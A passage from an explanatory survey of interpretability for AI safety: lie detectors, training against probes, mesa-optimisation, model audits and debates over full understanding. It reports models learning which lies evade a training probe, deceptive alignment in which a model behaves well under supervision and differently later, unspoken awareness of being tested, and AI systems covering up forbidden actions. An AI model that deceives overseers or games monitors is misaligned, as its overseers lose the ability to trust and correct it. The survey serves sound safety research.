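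Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive, and the paper argues that researchers don't have enough. It is most concerned with strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no such aim, and its behaviour may be closer to a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model told to play a liar may just be playing the role, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so that its false answer is sincere.

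A model's written reasoning can help researchers label which of its statements are lies, as it did for Cooney and colleagues, but proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test set therefore contains only lies that researchers already know how to expose in some setting, and those may be easier to detect than others.

No published experiment seems to have given a debate judge readings from a probe or an influence function, but the idea dates back to at least 2020. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the debaters inspect each other's internals and win by showing the judge evidence of deception. Hubinger noted that the debaters would need examples of deception to learn from, and producing them might mean building the deceptive models that the scheme is supposed to prevent.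 In 2025, Smith and colleagues still listed giving such tools to debaters as a possible use.

An experiment would need to compare judges with and without the readings, and test what happens when a reading is wrong. A judge who trusts a false alarm could reject an honest debater who had the better argument.

### Rewarding what the detector reads

For recursive reward modelling, Kirk and colleagues suggested that the helper AI could score the new system's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour. In its simplest form, the reward for an answer y would then be

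R′(y) = R(y) − λD(y),

where R(y) is the ordinary reward for behaviour, D(y) is the detector's score for deception, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is zero, the detector has no effect.

The formula penalises only detected deception, so a model can raise R′ either by becoming honest or by deceiving in ways that give a low D. Kirk and colleagues made this point about debates, where they feared that punishing deceit might produce only "cleverer deceitful behaviour".

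In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI tested when each outcome occurs. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

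They trained a probe on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. This is equivalent to R = 2 for every lie, minus a penalty of 3 if the probe flags it. Truthful answers flagged by mistake were not penalized, because they assumed that a careful reviewer would check each flagged answer.

If the probe catches a share p of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average reward of 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, against 1 for honesty. Honesty should therefore earn more once the probe catches more than a third of lies. Yet one model trained with a probe that caught 57% of lies went on to lie in 93% of its answers. Indiscriminate lying would have earned it about 0.3 per answer, so it must have learned which lies the probe would miss. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that their deceptive models nearly always evaded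 the probe used in training.

Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** With a probe that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%.
- **Less exploration.** The models above wrote their own answers during training and learned from the scores. When models learned from fixed pairs of answers instead, the share of lies stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.
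- **A strong tie to an honest starting model.** Training can include a penalty for drifting away from the original model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, increasing this penalty brought the share of lies down towards zero.

The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and had already been trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave were unsure whether the results would hold for larger models. Probes tend to improve with scale, but a larger model might need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. Developers of the most advanced models also tend to tie the trained model less closely to the starting model.

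The probe always read the activations of the original model, not the model in training, so training could change the wording of an answer but not the network the probe was reading. Kirk and colleagues had in mind a more ambitious reward, based on the new system's own reasoning, which this experiment doesn't test.

### The dispute over training on internal readings

Many safety researchers would rather not use interpretability tools in training. If developers never train on a detector, its results on the finished model are independent evidence. Once they do, a failure to detect lies could mean either that the model is honest or that training has made the detector useless. Cundy and Gleave agreed that optimising against a monitor generally seems unwise, but expected developers to do it anyway because it reduces the need for expensive human labels.

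Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* defends using interpretability in training. The company develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the practice. It argues that developers currently train a model, test it and guess what to change, when they could watch and guide what the model learns from each example. Goodfire accepts that naive training against a probe fails, but thinks that rejecting all such training would rule out better methods before anyone has tried them.

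Its main evidence is an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Goodfire used a probe as the reward and ran it on a frozen copy of the model, much as Cundy and Gleave did. According to the company, hallucinations fell, the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is a good sign, but strategic deception would be a harder test, because a model that makes up a fact isn't necessarily trying to hide anything.

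Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, to preserve an independent check. Fast tools would guide training, and slower, more thorough ones would examine the finished model. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend keeping some monitors out of training. Goodfire describes its solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used on a frontier model.

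The value of a held-out detector depends on how much it differs from the one used in training. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of lies. If their misses are independent, only 1% of lies get past both, but if they have the same blind spot, 10% still do. Goodfire concedes that today's most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent information. The square-brackets test suggests that lie detectors do have shared blind spots, since probes from several teams failed it in the same way.

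## Looking for hidden objectives and auditing finished models

A blind spot in a lie detector would matter most if training had produced a model with an objective of its own to hide. Kirk and colleagues discuss this danger as mesa-optimisation. An optimiser searches through options for the one that best meets an objective. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. The trained model may also be one if it has learned to compare possible actions and pick the best.

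### A model with its own objective

Suppose researchers train an agent to escape mazes in which every exit is green. The agent might learn to plan a route to the exit or to the nearest green thing. Either way, it behaves the same in training and earns the same reward. But if a new maze has a green chair nearer than the exit, the green-seeking agent will go to the chair, and it will get there efficiently because it can still plan.

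More formally, in situation s a mesa-optimiser chooses the action

a = argmaxₓ U(s, x),

where x runs over the actions it considers and U is its internal measure of how good each one is. The developers' reward R scores only the action that comes out. If U and R favour the same actions throughout training, the scores can't reveal which of them the model is pursuing. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model whose U agrees with R in new situations too. (Choosing a good R in the first place is a separate problem, outer alignment.)

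A capable model could make this worse. If it can detect that it is in training, it may deliberately score well so that training doesn't change its objective, then act differently after release, which researchers call deceptive alignment. More behavioural tests may not help, since U and R might differ only in situations that no test includes, or the model might recognise the test. Kirk and colleagues therefore saw a strong case for interpretability here. U is inside the model, so a good enough tool might find it before the model encounters a green chair.

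Kirk and colleagues ask whether a particular agent contains an unaligned mesa-optimiser, and whether a training process produces agents that do. Developers would have to ask the first question about every new model. Finding no unaligned mesa-optimiser in a few models doesn't answer the second. If 10% of the models a process produces contain one, even a perfect test would find none in a sample of 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

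For the question about the process, Kirk and colleagues recommended tools that follow training as it happens, including influence functions and Loss Change Allocation. The latter divides each change in the loss L among the weights θᵢ that moved:

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) Δθᵢ.

A large negative term means that changing this weight contributed a lot to improving the model. Researchers could use these terms to see which parts of a network are learning when an agent begins to plan, though they would still have to work out what it is planning for. Kirk and colleagues also liked methods that read an agent's internals without running it, even in simulation.

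### From maze-solvers to language models

Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner expected all this work to be about agents trained by reinforcement learning. Small agents suit it, because a maze has an obvious goal that researchers can look for inside the network. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* is a study of this kind. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), a severe critic of the field, called its technique promising in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, because researchers might need to find only the part of a network that holds its goal, and could then replace the goal without understanding the rest. But Charbel-Raphaël doubted that anyone could use the technique reliably against a deceptive model.

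Most researchers went on to study language models instead, including in nearly all the work on model diffing and lie detection. Kirk and colleagues were still partly right to focus on agents. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes systems that use tools, browse the internet, and write and run code. Kirk and colleagues did not foresee that the agents would be built from text predictors. This makes the search for U harder, because a maze-solver has one plausible goal and a few plausible substitutes, while a language model can play many characters and may not have a single stable objective.

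### How filtering could backfire

Kirk and colleagues thought that a strong and far-sighted optimiser should not produce unaligned mesa-optimisers, because they would do badly in the long run. If interpretability helped to predict how a model will behave in new situations, the training process could reject some unaligned mesa-optimisers. One caveat was that the optimiser has to be powerful already. A weaker one may be choosing between a misaligned model that plans and simpler models that don't. The misaligned planner may cope better with new situations, so better prediction would favour it.

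The other caveat is that filtering might do net harm if the misaligned models that survive are especially malicious. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 candidate models are aligned, 90 are misaligned and easy to catch, and 10 are misaligned in a way the audit never catches. The audit rejects 81 of the 90 and no aligned models.

| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 900 | 900 |
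| Misaligned, easy to catch | 90 | 9 |
| Misaligned, never caught | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 919 |
| Share misaligned | 10% | 2.1% |
| Share never caught | 1.0% | 1.09% |

If developers release one model at random from those that pass, they are much less likely to release a misaligned one and very slightly more likely to release one of the worst kind. Let E be the damage from an easily caught model and D the damage from one of the worst kind, which the audit never catches. The expected damage is 0.09E + 0.01D without the audit and (9E + 10D)/919 with it, so the audit does net harm only if D is more than 91 times E.

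That condition is demanding but not absurd. A misaligned model might do some harm and be easy to shut down if it is clumsy, but it might do something irreversible if it is careful.

The condition is much easier to meet if aligned models are rare. If the sizes of the first two groups are swapped, 90 candidates are aligned and 900 are easy to catch. If the audit again rejects 90% of the easy ones, 190 models pass and the share of the worst kind rises from 1% to 5.3%. The audit then does net harm once D is more than 10 times E.

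Overconfidence could also cancel the benefit of an audit. In the original pool, if D is 10 times E, the audit cuts the expected damage from 0.19E to about 0.12E. But developers may trust a model more because it has passed, and give it more access. If that makes any damage about 1.6 times as large, the audit's benefit disappears. In practice, overconfidence seems more likely to cause harm than the change in the pool, since it doesn't require the hidden models to be dozens of times worse.

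### Auditing a finished model

Kirk and colleagues objected to auditing on the grounds that developers who find a misaligned model can only train another and hope it is aligned. By the same numbers, this hardly matters in the original pool, where about 92% of models pass. In the pool where aligned models are rare, developers would need more than five full training runs on average to get one pass, and fewer than half of the models that passed would be aligned. In practice, retraining may be worse than drawing at random from the pool, because the same data and methods will tend to produce the same fault.

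The objection is strongest against an audit that returns only pass or fail. If the audit also shows what caused a failure, developers can change the training.

Researchers test their auditing methods on models in which they have planted faults. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company's pre-release methods could catch a model trained to sabotage Anthropic overtly, though an overt saboteur belongs with the 90 easy cases. The company also made the scenarios in Petri, its tool for automated behavioural audits, more realistic, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

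An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release found this kind of awareness by looking inside the model. Anthropic's researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor W tries to recover the activation from the text alone:

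z = V(h), ĥ = W(z).

Reinforcement learning trains the two together to bring ĥ as close as possible to h. The idea is that a good reconstruction is possible only if the text carries much of the information in the activation.

In the Opus 4.6 audit, the texts revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. An auditor who read only Claude's answers and written reasoning would have missed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. The discovery matters because good behaviour in a test counts for less if the model knew it was being tested, but it isn't evidence of a hidden objective.

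They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the autoencoder did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This matters for outside auditors, who may not have access to that data.

Training rewards the text only for being useful to the reconstructor, not for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the texts became more informative as training went on, in all three Claude models they measured. But the verbaliser is itself a language model, and *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* points out that it is powerful enough to make up information that was never in the activation, which a simple probe can't do. The same post describes a test model that researchers had trained to do whatever its scoring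 system would rate highly. The autoencoder missed this behaviour because it was reading an unsuitable layer, and training another for a different layer is expensive.

### The dispute over full understanding

Kirk and colleagues thought most alignment proposals would benefit from a global view of a model's reasoning. Researchers have since disagreed about whether such a view is achievable and whether it is worth the effort.

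In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël criticised interpretability for large models such as GPT, and admitted to overstating some claims to start an argument. The criticism was aimed mainly at the hope of listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise a gun. Worrying abilities such as hacking or manipulation depend on many harmless features working together, much as the danger of a substance depends on how its atoms combine. The features are also hard to list, because networks spread concepts across many neurons, and checking every combination would take far too much computation.

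Explaining a model's mechanism had not gone much better than listing its parts. Charbel-Raphaël's example was *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022), which traced how the small model GPT-2 completes a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". The resulting diagram was so complicated that Charbel-Raphaël estimated it would take a three-hour video to explain, and it still left out why the model was considering those two names in the first place.

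The most troubling argument, which Charbel-Raphaël took from Hubinger, applies even to a perfect interpretability tool. A deceptively aligned model may not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might behave well simply because it reasons that this is a good policy under supervision. An inspector looking for a plot would then find nothing, even though the model would still seize power if it got the chance.

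Charbel-Raphaël expected that if a laboratory discovered deception in a model, it would probably do so through ordinary prompting. The evidence since then is mixed. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of lie detectors, an AI that read the models' written reasoning detected lies better than every probe. But in the Opus 4.6 audit, the relevant awareness did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

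In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole style of argument because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* similarly argues that a general critique has to show that interpretability would fail to help in the vast majority of plausible futures, not just that it might fail. Both replies are fair, but they are better reasons to keep some people working on the problem than to rely on the results.

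Nanda, whose list of arguments for interpretability had prompted the critique, partly came to agree with it. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because it seemed harder for an AI to fake its thoughts than its answers, but gave up this view in 2025. Researchers can find evidence of deception, but to rule it out they would need to know that their tools had missed nothing, and today's tools leave part of every model unexplained. Researchers also have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. Nanda thought that methods based on outputs had equally serious problems, and did not expect any current approach to be highly reliable against a superintelligent system. Nanda still considered interpretability worth having as one of several layers of defence, provided it makes different mistakes from the others.

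On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and try more complicated ones only when those fail. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested as one reason for the change.

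*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this approach selects for work that scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and only the high-scoring work will survive if it has to compete on every task with less demanding methods that only read outputs.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, argued for continued ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared interpretability to fixing software. A programmer can print a few values and guess at the fault, but one who steps through the program with a debugger often discovers at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expected advanced AI to look very different from today's models. If developers understand why a safety method works, they have some chance of knowing when it will stop working.

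Gao could point to progress since the 2022 explanation of GPT-2, which involved more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. The sparse models needed only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of similar complexity. However, OpenAI built those models to be readable, so the comparison favours them, and Gao conceded that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Gao's next goal was a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

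One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible in principle, because the world is very detailed, a capable AI absorbs much of that detail, and no human can hold it all in mind. Looking up only the relevant part doesn't solve this, because a person can't be sure of the answer without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. The commenter still wanted the ambitious research to continue as part of a wider portfolio, so the practical disagreement was smaller than the titles suggest. Another commenter raised the problem that Cundy and Gleave had measured, which is that using a detector's signal gives models an incentive to evade it. Developers who understood the fault could instead correct it at the source.

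### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been one of the strongest supporters of fully explaining a model's mechanisms, but this had proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now puts more of its effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main applied goals are to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

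Part of the reason is that easier methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may be getting less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to the system card published with the model. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings weaken the 2023 argument that researchers would do better to read what the model writes.

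Real incidents are another reason. Lindsey mentions AI systems that tried to hack real targets and to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and which details of the situation influenced it. Answering these questions requires local explanations, which cover a single episode and which Kirk and colleagues considered less useful for most purposes.

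Translating activations into text has proved more tractable than full explanation, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. Its team is also improving simpler tools, such as the Jacobian lens, which picks out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many such tables from different positions in a text, but some positions are noisy and distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activations into clusters, computes a table for each cluster and learns to ignore the clusters that give poor readings. This version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the result as preliminary.

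A monitor in production has to check new activity constantly, which makes it a repeated task in the 2020 survey's sense, and it has to be trustworthy and use few resources. Lindsey says the text-based tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
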